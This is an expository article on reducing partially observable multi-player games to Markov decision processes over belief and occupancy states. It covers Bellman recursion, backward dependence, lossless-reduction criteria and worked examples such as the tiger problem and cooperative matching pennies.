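# Reducing games with private histories to Markov decision processes over belief and occupancy states

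## What makes a game non-Markovian and multi-objective?

Dynamic programming solves problems that involve a sequence of decisions by working backward from the last one. At each point, it replaces everything that could happen later with a single number, the value of being there. Bellman introduced the principle in the 1950s for one decision maker facing chance, and Shapley extended it to two opponents who can both see the state of play, as Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues recount in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025). The method fits games with private information badly, because a card player who cannot see the other hand has to consider how the opponent has played so far, and a calculation that covers only what follows the present position leaves this out. Researchers have responded by redefining the position as a probability distribution over the cards and everything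 each player has seen and done.

### Bellman's equation

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a single decision maker acting over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward for each transition, a starting distribution, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the transition rule: the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. Write V(s) for the largest expected discounted reward that the decision maker can obtain from state s. Bellman's equation then says

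V(s) = max over actions a of E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ],

where R is the reward and the expectation runs over the next state s′.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, illustrates this with a corridor of three cells: left, middle and right. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. The only reward is 1 for entering the right cell, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. With one step left, the middle cell is worth 0.8 and the left cell is worth 0, since the reward is out of reach. With two steps left, the left cell is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.576, and the middle cell is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.944. With no limit on the number of steps, these values rise to 0.857 and 0.976. The calculation takes little work because the middle cell's value of 0.8 can be used directly to compute the left cell's value, regardless of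 how the walker reached the middle or how it had been choosing its steps.

The method also works when a single decision maker cannot see the state. The decision maker instead uses a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden state given what it knows. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a sensor reports which of two rooms contains an object and is correct with probability 0.85. Starting from even odds, one report of "left" raises the belief in the left room to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.97. The decision maker can then forget the reports and keep the 0.97, because every future probability depends on the past only through that number. Bellman's equation holds again, with beliefs in place of states. To compute the belief with Bayes' rule, the decision maker needs only the actions it took and the observations it received. It remembers both, so the belief does not depend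 on the policy that produced the actions.

### Private histories

In a partially observable stochastic game (POSG), several players act in an environment whose state is hidden from them. At each stage, each player chooses an action without seeing the others' choices. The state then changes at random, with probabilities that depend on all the players' actions, and each player receives a reward and a private observation. Some versions add public observations that everyone sees.

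A player's history is everything it has observed and done up to a given stage. A decision rule assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to every history the player could have at one stage, including the many that never occur in a given play of the game. Control theorists often call a decision rule a prescription. A policy, or strategy, is a sequence of decision rules, one for each stage.

These games fall into three classes according to their rewards. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. The planning literature calls such a game a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. General-sum games allow any rewards, so the players' interests may agree in some situations and conflict in others.

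Even in the most cooperative of these classes, a player's belief about the world is not enough to choose the best action. Garrido-Merchán describes two rescuers and a victim who is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each rescuer hears a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8, then enters one door. Together they score 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the empty one and, in one version, −20 if they split up. A rescuer who hears "left" believes the victim is behind the left door with probability 0.8. If the partner always goes left, going left has an expected score of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and going right scores −20. If the partner always goes right, going left scores −20, and going right has an expected score of −6. The better door therefore depends on the partner's rule, even though the rescuer's belief about the victim is the same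 in both cases.

A player therefore needs a joint belief about the state and the other players' histories, along with the rules those players use to turn histories into actions. The other players need the same about this player, which leads to beliefs about beliefs, and so on. Garrido-Merchán concludes that no finite summary of a player's own past suffices in general.

### Equilibrium and the minimax value

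What counts as a solution depends on the class of game. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, considered games in which each combination of strategies, one per player, determines a payoff for each player, and allowed players to randomise among their strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a common-payoff game, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, since any change that benefited one player would benefit all of them. But an equilibrium need not be the best joint policy. Suppose two players each receive 10 when both choose A, 0 when both choose B and −5 when they differ. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to A alone lowers the reward to −5.

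Zero-sum games have a sharper notion, the minimax value, which is the most that one player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. A variant of matching pennies in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates it. Player 1 wins 1 if both coins show heads, 2 if both show tails, and nothing if they differ. If Player 1 shows heads with probability q, it wins q on average against heads and 2(1 − q) against tails. The smaller of the two is largest at q = 2/3, so Player 1 can guarantee an average of 2/3. Player 2 can also hold Player 1 to that average by showing heads with probability 2/3. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the most Player 1 can secure and the least Player 2 can hold it to are equal in every finite zero-sum game. Escudie and colleagues rely on an extension of the theorem to zero-sum POSGs with a finite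 horizon and players who forget nothing.

Shapley proved that this value can replace the maximum in Bellman's equation as long as both players can see the state, so opposed interests alone do not invalidate the recursion. In a two-state example from Garrido-Merchán, play alternates between a matrix game worth 0 and one worth 1, with γ = 0.9. The values satisfy V(0) = 0.9 V(1) and V(1) = 1 + 0.9 V(0), which gives V(0) ≈ 4.74 and V(1) ≈ 5.26.

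### When the last stage depends on an earlier policy

Hidden moves can make a game non-Markovian. One example is cooperative matching pennies, from *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023). A blue player chooses heads or tails, and a red player then chooses without seeing blue's choice. Both earn 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise.

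Backward induction starts with red, who moves last. If red could see blue's coin, the last stage would be worth 1 whatever blue had done. Since red can't see it, red earns p on average by choosing heads and 1 − p by choosing tails, where p is the probability that blue chooses heads. The last stage is therefore worth max(p, 1 − p). This is 0.5 if blue tosses a fair coin, 0.9 if blue picks heads nine times in ten, and 1 if blue always picks the same side. Computing the value of the last stage thus requires blue's policy, but backward induction was supposed to use that value to find blue's policy. Sokota and colleagues call this the backward dependence problem. The value from some point onwards depends on the policies that led up to it as well as on those that follow.

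The course notes *Designer's Approach* point out that the proof of Bellman's recursion averages over what the decision maker will know at the next stage, which is legitimate only if that includes everything known now. A single agent with a perfect memory satisfies this condition, but the step fails in the coin game because the mover at stage two does not know blue's choice, which the mover at stage one knew. Yüksel (2018) observes more generally that in decentralised control, where several controllers act on different data, information usually does not nest in this way and the classical methods usually do not apply.

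The dependence is harder to handle when the players compete. In the game of Kubicek and colleagues, Player 2 moves first and conceals the coin. If p is again the first mover's probability of heads, Player 1 should always show heads when p is above 2/3 and always show tails when it is below. Blue would gladly tell red what p is, but Player 2 doesn't want to tell Player 1, and may change p if Player 1 comes to rely on it.

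The algorithm of Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, can still work backwards without fixing p. It discards a strategy whenever another does at least as well against everything the other players might do. When the players have the same payoffs, the remaining strategies include an optimal solution. But the algorithm outputs a set of strategies, whereas Bellman's equation would give a value. In the coin game, it can't discard any of red's strategies, because heads is better for some values of p and tails for others.

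### What "non-Markovian" means here

A POSG is non-Markovian in the sense that the current state, or a player's belief about it, does not determine the best move, even though the hidden state still follows a Markov rule. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way. In its games, a leader commits to a policy and a follower then picks a best response. Both players see the state but not each other's actions. The paper still calls the problem non-Markovian from the follower's perspective, because the correct interpretation of a leader's action depends on the history.

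Dibangoye and colleagues use the centipede game as their running example. Two players take turns either to continue or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Under backward induction, each player takes immediately because the other would take at the next turn, so the game ends at the first move with 1 for the leader and 0 for the follower. If the leader commits to continuing at its second turn, the follower has a reason to continue too, and they can reach an outcome of 2 for the leader and 4 for the follower. Stage-by-stage optimisation never selects that commitment, because taking at the second turn gives the leader a higher payoff. Dibangoye and colleagues prove more generally that re-optimising the leader's rule at just one stage, even with the follower's correct long-run values, can produce a policy that is no longer the leader's best commitment.

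### Payoffs with one entry per player

The centipede game has a second difficulty, which would remain even if no player had private information. In a general-sum game, each outcome has a list of payoffs, one per player, and these lists can't always be ranked from best to worst as single numbers can.

In the battle of the sexes, two players each choose opera or football. They get 2 and 1 if both choose opera, 1 and 2 if both choose football, and nothing if they choose differently. The game has three equilibria, worth (2, 1), (1, 2) and, when both randomise, (2/3, 2/3). An earlier stage could let the first player take a sure 1.5 and leave. Playing on is then right if the later game is worth 2 to that player, and wrong if it is worth 1 or 2/3. Bellman's equation does not determine which of the three equilibria to use. The problem remains even when states are fully visible. Garrido-Merchán reports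 a 2005 result by Zinkevich and colleagues that some pairs of such general-sum games have identical action values, but their only stationary equilibria differ. Any procedure that derives a policy from those values alone must therefore be wrong in one of the two games.

Dibangoye and colleagues describe the leader's problem as multi-objective for a related reason. An action that is optimal against one of the follower's best responses may be poor against another. The leader cares only about its own reward, but the follower chooses its response based on the follower's reward, so the leader's planner has to track both rewards.

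"Multi-objective" more often describes a single agent with several reward signals, such as a trader who wants high profit and low risk. The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes games in which each player receives a single reward from games in which each player receives a vector of rewards. Lin, He and colleagues (2025) study the second kind in a Markov setting in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*. In their example, two traffic signals at neighbouring junctions must each balance throughput against fairness between its queues. They look for joint policies at which no player can improve one of its own objectives without worsening another. They prove that these policies are exactly the Nash equilibria of the single-reward games formed by replacing each player's objectives with a positively weighted sum of them.

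Weights can therefore combine one player's objectives into a single number, but they cannot combine the objectives of different players in the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. The sum of the payoffs is highest under mutual cooperation, but either player could then gain 2 by defecting alone. Maximising the sum would solve a team problem, and self-interested players would abandon the solution.

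### Choosing rules instead of actions

One way to avoid backward dependence is to choose the players' decision rules before the game begins. A planner who knows the rules of the game and all the probabilities, but sees none of the play, chooses these decision rules stage by stage. *Designer's Approach* traces this construction to Witsenhausen, who called it the standard form. The planner remembers everything it has chosen, so its information only grows, and the step that failed for the players is valid for the planner.

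In cooperative matching pennies, the planner first chooses blue's rule by choosing p. The planner's state is then the distribution (p, 1 − p) over blue's hidden coin. The value of the last stage is now a function of this state, V₂(p) = max(p, 1 − p). The value of the first stage is the maximum of V₂(p) over p, which is 1, reached at p = 0 or p = 1. The recursion therefore gives the correct solution, in which blue always shows the same side and red matches it. In a larger game, the corresponding state is the occupancy state, a joint distribution over the hidden state and every player's history.

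The drawback is that the planner must choose functions. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, note that each step becomes a search over control laws, whereas ordinary dynamic programming searches over actions. The two rescuers have only two doors to choose from, but each rescuer has four possible rules for turning a signal into a door, so the planner has sixteen pairs of rules to compare. Garrido-Merchán compares them and finds that when the penalty for splitting up is 20, the best pair ignores the signals and scores 0 on average. When the penalty is 2, the best pair follows the signals and scores 5.36.

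Unlike teammates, opponents cannot agree on the planner's choices before they start. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) bases its recursion on the planner's distribution but acknowledges that neither player observes it. According to *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026), a zero-sum game needs a state that makes the interaction Markovian and still respects the limits on what each player can know. In the coin game of Kubicek and colleagues, the planner's state is the number p, which Player 2 has good reason to hide from Player 1.

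## What must a reduction preserve to be lossless?

Replacing a game with a planner's decision process changes who chooses, what they choose and what they know at the time. The new problem can have the same value as the game and still yield strategies that no player could use. Several papers since 2025 call a reduction "lossless" if it passes three tests meant to prevent this.

### The three tests

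Escudie and colleagues apply three tests to reductions of two-player zero-sum games. Value preservation means that every joint policy has the same expected return as its counterpart in the reduced game. Equilibrium correspondence means that the original and reduced games have matching equilibria. Information compatibility means that the reduced game gives players no knowledge they lacked in the original game and keeps every distinction they could act on. They reject earlier reductions to games over occupancy states and over public beliefs because both fail equilibrium correspondence.

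The papers disagree about how the equilibria of the original and reduced games must match. In their introduction, Escudie and colleagues call for a bijection, a one-to-one pairing that includes every equilibrium of both games. Their formal definition is looser and requires only that each equilibrium of one game induce an equilibrium of the other. Dibangoye and colleagues work with strong Stackelberg equilibria, the leader's best commitments when the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. They require a surjection from the original equilibria onto the reduced ones that leaves both players' payoffs unchanged. Several original equilibria may then map to the same reduced equilibrium, but every reduced equilibrium comes from at least one original. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, by three of the four authors who had called for a bijection, also requires only a surjective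 mapping and does not specify its direction.

A strict bijection between the equilibria of the original and reduced games is hard to achieve if a policy in the reduced game assigns a decision rule to every state, including states that its own earlier choices rule out. Two policies that differ only at those states produce identical play, so one original equilibrium can correspond to many reduced ones. A solver who wants one good strategy needs only a way to map any reduced equilibrium back to the original game, but that isn't enough to determine whether the original equilibrium is unique.

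The value tests also differ. Escudie and colleagues compare all joint policies, whereas Dibangoye and colleagues require only that each leader policy have some counterpart with the same value to the leader. On its own, that condition would allow the reduced model to contain extra policies with values that no leader in the original game could reach. Their version of information compatibility rules out such policies by forbidding any added observability or freedom of decision.

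### Where the tests come from

All these papers credit the idea to Sanjari, Başar and Yüksel (2021), in *Isomorphism Properties of Optimality and Equilibrium Solutions under Equivalent Information Structure Transformations*. That paper studies static reduction, which converts a game in which one player's action affects what another observes into one in which observations come from chance alone. Its theorems establish when the conversion preserves equilibria. The paper does not use the word "lossless" or list three tests.

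An older condition, which Yüksel attributes to Witsenhausen, is closer in form to the three tests. Two information structures are equivalent if players can carry out the same policies under either, equivalent policies have the same cost, and any constraints on policies carry over. Witsenhausen was concerned with teams, so the condition does not mention equilibria. The definition used since 2025 appears to add Sanjari and colleagues' question to this condition.

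Sanjari and colleagues' positive result covers reductions that do not depend on the players' policies. Suppose a second player sees the first player's move, heads or tails, through a noisy channel that is correct nine times in ten. A modeller can replace the signal with an independent fair coin and multiply the payoffs by 1.8 when the coin agrees with the move and by 0.2 when it does not. Each policy remains the same function from signal to action and keeps the same expected payoff, since 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. They prove that a combination of policies is a Nash equilibrium of the original game exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the reduced game.

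The result fails when the reduction uses one player's policy to decode another's observation. In one example, the first player chooses a number u₁. The second player sees ω + u₁, where ω is random noise, along with whatever the first player knew, and then chooses u₂. Each player wants to minimize the squared distance between the total u₁ + u₂ + ω and a target, which is 0 for the second player and a nonzero number B for the first. If the second player always chooses u₂ = −(ω + u₁), the total is 0 whatever the first player does, so u₁ = 0 is a best response and the two policies form an equilibrium.

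Anyone who knows the first player's policy can subtract u₁ from the observation and recover ω, so showing ω to the second player directly leaves the costs of corresponding policies unchanged. But u₂ then no longer responds when the first player changes u₁. The first player shifts the total to B, the second would then shift it back to 0, and no pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium.

The translation in the example with B fails because it mixes the players' policies. Translating the second player's policy requires the first player's policy, so a deviation by one player in the original game becomes a change by both in the reduced game. The equilibria of the two games correspond if the reduction translates each player's policies separately, covers every policy in the reduced game and preserves every player's payoff under every combination of policies. Any profitable deviation in one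 game then has a counterpart in the other. Garrido-Merchán infers that a reduction preserves the set of solutions because it preserves the value of each strategy profile. For Nash equilibria, that inference also requires each player's policies to be translated separately.

### From the optimal value to playable policies

At a minimum, a reduction must preserve the optimal value. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a common-payoff game treated as a Markov decision process over joint actions. If two players earn 1 for showing matching coins, the reduced problem correctly has value 1. Both heads–heads and tails–tails achieve it, so players who choose separately still don't know which to pick.

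A reduction preserves more if it keeps the value of every policy profile, because an analyst can then compare any two profiles. The example with B shows that even such a reduction can fail to preserve the equilibria. Similarly, Sanjari and colleagues prove that a policy-dependent reduction keeps a team's best joint policy but can lose joint policies that no member can improve alone.

One of their team examples also shows why information compatibility needs its own test. Let both players minimize the cost (u₁ − u₂ + ω)² − u₁²/2. If the second player sees ω and plays u₂ = ω, the cost is u₁²/2, so the first player does best with u₁ = 0 and the pair is in equilibrium. If the second player sees only ω + u₁ and plays that number, its action is the same as long as u₁ = 0. But the cost is now −u₁²/2, which the first player can lower without limit, so the pair is no longer in equilibrium. If the second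 player sees both ω + u₁ and u₁, it can subtract u₁ to recover ω and play u₂ = ω again, which restores the equilibrium. As long as the first player keeps to its policy, the second player could work out u₁ without seeing it. Even so, the extra observation creates an equilibrium that does not carry back to the game without it.

The most demanding requirement is that players can execute the resulting policies using only what they know. In the previous section's hidden-coin game, Player 1 can't follow a rule that depends on p if only Player 2 knows p. Teammates avoid this problem by agreeing on their rules in advance and computing p from those rules. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach* uses one summary to compute values and another to extract policies, because the two tasks need not depend on the same information.

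### When a summary determines the optimal value

For a single planner, two conditions on a summary are enough to guarantee the optimal value. The game has stages t = 0, …, T − 1. At each stage, the planner chooses a joint decision rule dₜ, one rule for each player, from a set that depends only on t. The list of rules chosen before stage t is θₜ = (d₀, …, dₜ₋₁). Given the model of the game, θₜ determines the probability of every state and every history at stage t, and therefore the expected reward rₜ(θₜ, dₜ) from choosing dₜ next.

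Let xₜ be a summary computed from θₜ, and suppose that functions τₜ and ρₜ exist such that, for every list and every next rule,

xₜ₊₁ = τₜ(xₜ, dₜ) and rₜ(θₜ, dₜ) = ρₜ(xₜ, dₜ).

The summary and the next rules determine both the next summary and the expected reward. Let Vₜ(θₜ) be the highest expected discounted reward obtainable from stage t onwards. We claim that Vₜ depends on θₜ only through xₜ.

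The proof works backwards. After the last stage no reward remains, so V_T = 0 for every list and the claim holds. Now suppose it holds at stage t + 1, so that Vₜ₊₁(θₜ₊₁) = vₜ₊₁(xₜ₊₁) for some function vₜ₊₁. Then

Vₜ(θₜ) = max over dₜ of [ rₜ(θₜ, dₜ) + γ Vₜ₊₁(θₜ, dₜ) ]
= max over dₜ of [ ρₜ(xₜ, dₜ) + γ vₜ₊₁(τₜ(xₜ, dₜ)) ].

The last line depends on θₜ only through xₜ, which proves the claim for stage t and, by induction, for every earlier stage. A planner who picks a maximising rule at each summary obtains the optimal value. If there are infinitely many rules and none is best, a supremum replaces the maximum and the argument is otherwise the same. The planner observes nothing during play, so xₜ and dₜ determine the next summary, and the recursion needs no average over next states.

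### When one player deviates

This proof assumes a single decision-maker who always knows the summary. But checking an equilibrium requires holding the other players' policies fixed while one player tries alternatives. If the summary depends on everyone's rules, it changes when that player deviates. Showing the others the new summary would reveal a deviation they could not observe. If they keep using the old summary, they act on an outdated description of play.

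*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012) identifies a step that works for teams but fails for games. For a team, the analyst can add past decision rules to what the players know, solve the resulting easier problem, and translate the solution back into strategies that use only the original information, at the same expected cost. This works because teammates who follow an agreed plan can reconstruct the rules it prescribed. In a game, equilibrium strategies that use the added information may respond to a change in an opponent's rules, and players with only the original information cannot reproduce that response.

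One safe arrangement gives each player its own summary, which the player updates from its own choices of rules. Together, the summaries determine the expected rewards for any rules the players choose. A deviation then changes only the deviator's summary. Every original policy remains available with its original payoffs, so the player-by-player argument applies and the equilibria carry over.

### The list of past rules always works

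The simplest summary is the list θₜ. Appending dₜ gives the next list, and the list determines the expected reward by construction, so both conditions hold in any finite-horizon problem. In a game, each player can keep a list of its own past rules, which it knows regardless of what the opponent does. Policies in the reduced game remain the same sequences of rules, so the reduction passes all three tests.

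This is why Witsenhausen's 1973 standard form is so general. Yüksel notes that it gives a dynamic program for any team whose members act in a predetermined order. Witsenhausen had not shown that the recursion was well defined for continuous observations and actions, but Yüksel proves that it is for a different choice of state and action.

A reduction can therefore be lossless without saving any work, because working backwards through all the lists amounts to trying every policy. Suppose two players each have two actions and two possible observations after every stage. At stages 0, 1, 2 and 3, a player has 1, 2, 4 and 8 possible observation sequences, and so 2, 4, 16 and 256 deterministic rules. After four stages, each player has 32,768 possible lists of rules, and the pair has about 1.07 billion combinations.

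An occupancy state defined over complete histories does little to reduce this count. Complete histories include past actions, so one can recover each player's rule from the distribution at every history that occurs with positive probability. Two lists of rules therefore lead to the same occupancy state only if they agree at all of these histories. Escudie and colleagues likewise build a player's next local state by appending the rule the player has just chosen. A useful reduction has to merge more pasts than this or give the value function a shape that makes it easier to compute.

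### Two pasts that merge

Pasts can merge in a slightly modified game of cooperative matching pennies. Blue privately sees a fair signal, "heads" or "tails", before choosing a side of its coin. Blue has four deterministic rules: always show heads, always show tails, copy the signal, or reverse it. Red then chooses a side without seeing the signal or blue's coin, and both players earn 1 if their coins match.

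Let p be the probability that blue shows heads.

| Blue's rule | p | Reward if red shows heads | Reward if red shows tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always tails | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy the signal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reverse the signal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The signal always matches the coin under copying and never matches it under reversing, so these two pasts produce different joint distributions over signal and coin. But p determines the reward from either of red's choices, and no stage follows, so both conditions hold. The planner can therefore replace the four pasts with three values of p without loss.

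The same merger fails if red sees blue's coin and has to name the signal. Naming the side it sees earns red 1 if blue copied the coin and 0 if blue reversed it, in which case naming the other side earns 1. The optimal value of the last stage is 1 in both cases, so a planner who knows only p = 0.5 still has the correct value but can't tell which rule to give red. Because the reward for naming the visible side depends on which past occurred, the merger violates the condition on expected rewards. That condition has to hold for every next rule, since two pasts can have the same optimal value but need different rules to achieve it.

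When players have different goals, pasts with identical futures may still differ in what each player has already earned. For policies that depend only on the current state, Dibangoye and colleagues treat two pasts as duplicates only if they give the same belief about the current state and the same accumulated rewards for leader and follower. The accumulated rewards matter because the follower's best response maximises its total reward over the whole game.

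A reduction can also be useful when it merges almost nothing. If blue can randomise, p can take any value from 0 to 1, and a table indexed by lists of rules would need infinitely many entries. But the value of the original matching task is max(p, 1 − p), which two straight lines describe completely. Escudie and colleagues prove a weaker property for zero-sum games in general, that the optimal value is uniformly continuous in the occupancy state. Occupancy states, unlike bare lists of rules, have a measure of distance between them, and those that are close together have similar values. An algorithm can therefore compute values at a sample of occupancy states and estimate the rest, with an error that depends on the distance to the nearest sample.

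## What replaces the history when all players share one goal?

A single decision maker can replace its history with a probability distribution over the hidden state. Teammates who see different things need a joint distribution over the hidden state and what each of them has seen and done.

### The belief state of a single decision maker

Suppose the decision maker currently gives each state s the probability b(s). It takes action a and receives observation o. Let P(s′, o | s, a) be the probability, according to the model, that the state moves from s to s′ and produces observation o. The probability of reaching s′ and observing o is the sum over s of b(s) P(s′, o | s, a). Dividing by the total probability of the observation gives the new belief:

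b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) P(s′, o | s, a) / P(o | b, a),

where P(o | b, a) adds up the numerator over all s′.

Bellman's equation then runs over beliefs:

Vₜ(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) Vₜ₊₁(b′) ],

where R(b, a) is the average reward of a under b, and b′ is the belief that follows from b, a and o. Garrido-Merchán credits this reduction to Åström (1965), and credits Smallwood and Sondik (1973) with showing that the value function has a convenient shape.

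*Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) points out that the belief is more practical than the record of actions and observations because it always has one entry per state, while the record grows at every stage. Other summaries would also work. According to *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), a summary is sufficient if the decision maker can update it from its last value, the last action and the new observation, and if it gives the hidden state the same probabilities as the full record.

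The standard example is the tiger problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal odds, and treasure is behind the other. The player can open a door or listen, and listening produces a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. The sensor in the first section has the same accuracy, so one growl from the left again gives a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is there, and a second raises it to about 0.97. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the belief returns to 0.5, and the player can act as if it had heard nothing.

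To illustrate the recursion, suppose the reward is 10 for finding the treasure, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening. The player has three moves, the game ends if the player opens a door, and there is no discounting. If the tiger is on the left with probability b, the expected reward for opening the right door is 110b − 100. This is −45 at a belief of 0.5, −6.5 at 0.85 and about 6.68 at 0.97. On the last move, the player should therefore open the right door at 0.97 and listen, for a reward of −1, at the other two beliefs.

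When two moves are left and the belief is 0.85, the next growl has a 0.745 probability of agreeing with the first. Listening is worth −1 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 1, or about 3.72, much better than opening a door immediately. With three moves left and even odds, listening leads to a belief of 0.85 in one door or the other, so the game is worth −1 + 3.72 = 2.72. The best plan is to listen twice and open a door only if the growls agree.

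### Why separate beliefs fail a team

Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016), in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, use a version of the tiger problem with two players who hear separate growls and cannot communicate. They share every reward:

| | Partner listens | Partner opens treasure door | Partner opens tiger door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player listens | −2 | 9 | −101 |
| Player opens treasure door | 9 | 20 | −100 |
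| Player opens tiger door | −101 | −100 | −50 |

Suppose both players have listened twice, one move remains, and one player has heard two growls from the left. That player believes with probability 0.97 that the tiger is behind the left-hand door. If its partner always listens, its best action is to open the right-hand door, which earns about 5.7 on average. But if its partner always opens the left-hand door, the player should open that door too, even though the tiger is almost certainly behind it. That earns about −48 on average, compared with about −98 for listening and −100 for opening the right-hand door. As with the rescuers in the first section, the best action depends on the partner's rule.

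A player could try to predict its partner's action from its own belief, but the partner may have heard something else. In this example, there is about a 4% chance that the partner has heard two growls from the right and is just as confident that the tiger is on the right. Nayyar and colleagues describe this as a general obstacle because players with different information form different beliefs, so their predictions of future costs may be inconsistent.

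### The occupancy state

The planner from the earlier sections avoids this problem by choosing everyone's decision rules in advance. Its state at stage t is the occupancy state ξₜ. Each entry ξₜ(s, h) is the probability that the game is in state s and the players' joint history is h, given the starting distribution and the rules d₀, …, dₜ₋₁.

The two rescuers from the first section, with equally likely doors and private signals of accuracy 0.8, provide a small example. Before they move, the occupancy state has eight entries:

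| Signals of rescuers 1 and 2 | Victim on the left | Victim on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Left, right | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Right, left | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Right, right | 0.02 | 0.32 |

The entry 0.32, for example, is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8. Both rescuers hear "left" with probability 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34. If their signals were independent, this would be 0.25. The signals are correlated because both depend on where the victim is, and a separate distribution for each rescuer would lose that correlation.

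The expected reward of a joint rule d is an average over these entries:

R(ξₜ, d) = Σ over s and h of ξₜ(s, h) R(s, d(h)).

Suppose the team now earns 1 if both rescuers enter the victim's door and 0 otherwise. If both follow their signals, they succeed when both signals are correct, which has probability 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64. If both always go left, they succeed whenever the victim is there, which has probability 0.32 + 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.5. If one follows its signal and the other always goes left, they succeed with probability 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.4. Following both signals is the best of the sixteen pairs of rules.

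A planner who could see both signals would do better, sending both rescuers to the likelier door and succeeding with probability 0.8. But rescuer 2 would then sometimes have to go left after hearing "right", because of a signal it never received. Dibangoye and colleagues therefore restrict joint rules to separable ones, in which each player's action depends only on that player's own history.

This restriction makes the planner's problem harder than that of a single decision maker, who can choose the best action for each history separately. The planner has to choose one action for rescuer 2 after "right", which affects four of the eight entries in the table, even though the best action for one entry may be bad for another.

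### From one occupancy state to the next

After the players act and receive new observations, their histories become longer. If a and o now stand for the actions and observations of all the players, the update is

ξₜ₊₁(s′, (h, a, o)) = Σₛ ξₜ(s, h) P(s′, o | s, a) if dₜ(h) = a, and 0 otherwise.

The sum is the same as in the Bayes update, but it isn't divided by the probability of the observation. A decision maker that hears a growl discards the cases in which it would have heard something else. The planner doesn't learn which observations occurred, so it keeps every case with its probability. Together, ξₜ and dₜ determine the next occupancy state.

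In the two-player tiger problem, if both players listen at the first stage, the entry for a tiger on the left and two growls from the left is 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.36. If one player listens while the other opens the left door, the tiger moves to a random door and the growls carry no information. Each of the eight combinations of tiger position and growls then has probability 0.125.

With the occupancy state as the summary, the planner's recursion from the previous section becomes

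Vₜ(ξₜ) = max over dₜ of [ R(ξₜ, dₜ) + γ Vₜ₊₁(ξₜ₊₁) ].

The theorem that justifies this equation first appeared in a 2013 conference paper of the same title by Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues. The equation describes a Markov decision process whose states are occupancy states and whose actions are joint decision rules. By the theorem, this process has the same optimal value as the original Dec-POMDP, and an optimal policy for it gives the players an optimal joint policy.

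The proof in the 2016 article splits the probability of a next state and history into the probability that the current rule selects the required actions, the model's probability of the transition and observations, and the current occupancy state. None of these requires any earlier rule, so the next occupancy state can be computed from the current one and the current rule. The expected reward also depends only on the current occupancy state and rule. These are the two conditions from the previous section, so the backward induction given there completes the proof.

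To extract a policy, the planner starts with the initial distribution, chooses a maximising joint rule, computes the next occupancy state and repeats this until the last stage. Because the occupancy state changes deterministically, the result is a single list of joint rules. Each player receives its own part of the list.

The players do not need to compute the occupancy state during play. Unlike a single decision maker with a belief state, each player must remember its own history, because it looks up the action that its rule assigns to that history. The theorem lets the planner calculate value without the history, but the players' rules still depend on it.

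The planner can also break each joint choice into smaller ones. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) describes a planner that chooses one player's rule at a time, using a modified occupancy state that records the choices already made in that stage. With the two rescuers, it would fix rescuer 1's rule and then find the best rule for rescuer 2. Repeating this for each of rescuer 1's rules finds the same best pair as comparing all the pairs at once, and the paper proves that the sequential method is lossless in general.

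### Which parts of the past the planner can drop

Oliehoek (2013) presented a closely related result at the same conference in *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs*. "Plan-time" means that the planner uses the summary to compute a policy, but the players do not use it during play.

Oliehoek gives two versions. The first is a distribution over the players' joint histories of actions and observations. It leaves out the hidden state because anyone who knows the joint history and the initial distribution can compute the state's probabilities with Bayes' rule. This version works for both random and deterministic policies. But as the previous section explained, histories that include actions reveal the rules that produced them, so different deterministic policies lead to different distributions and cannot be merged.

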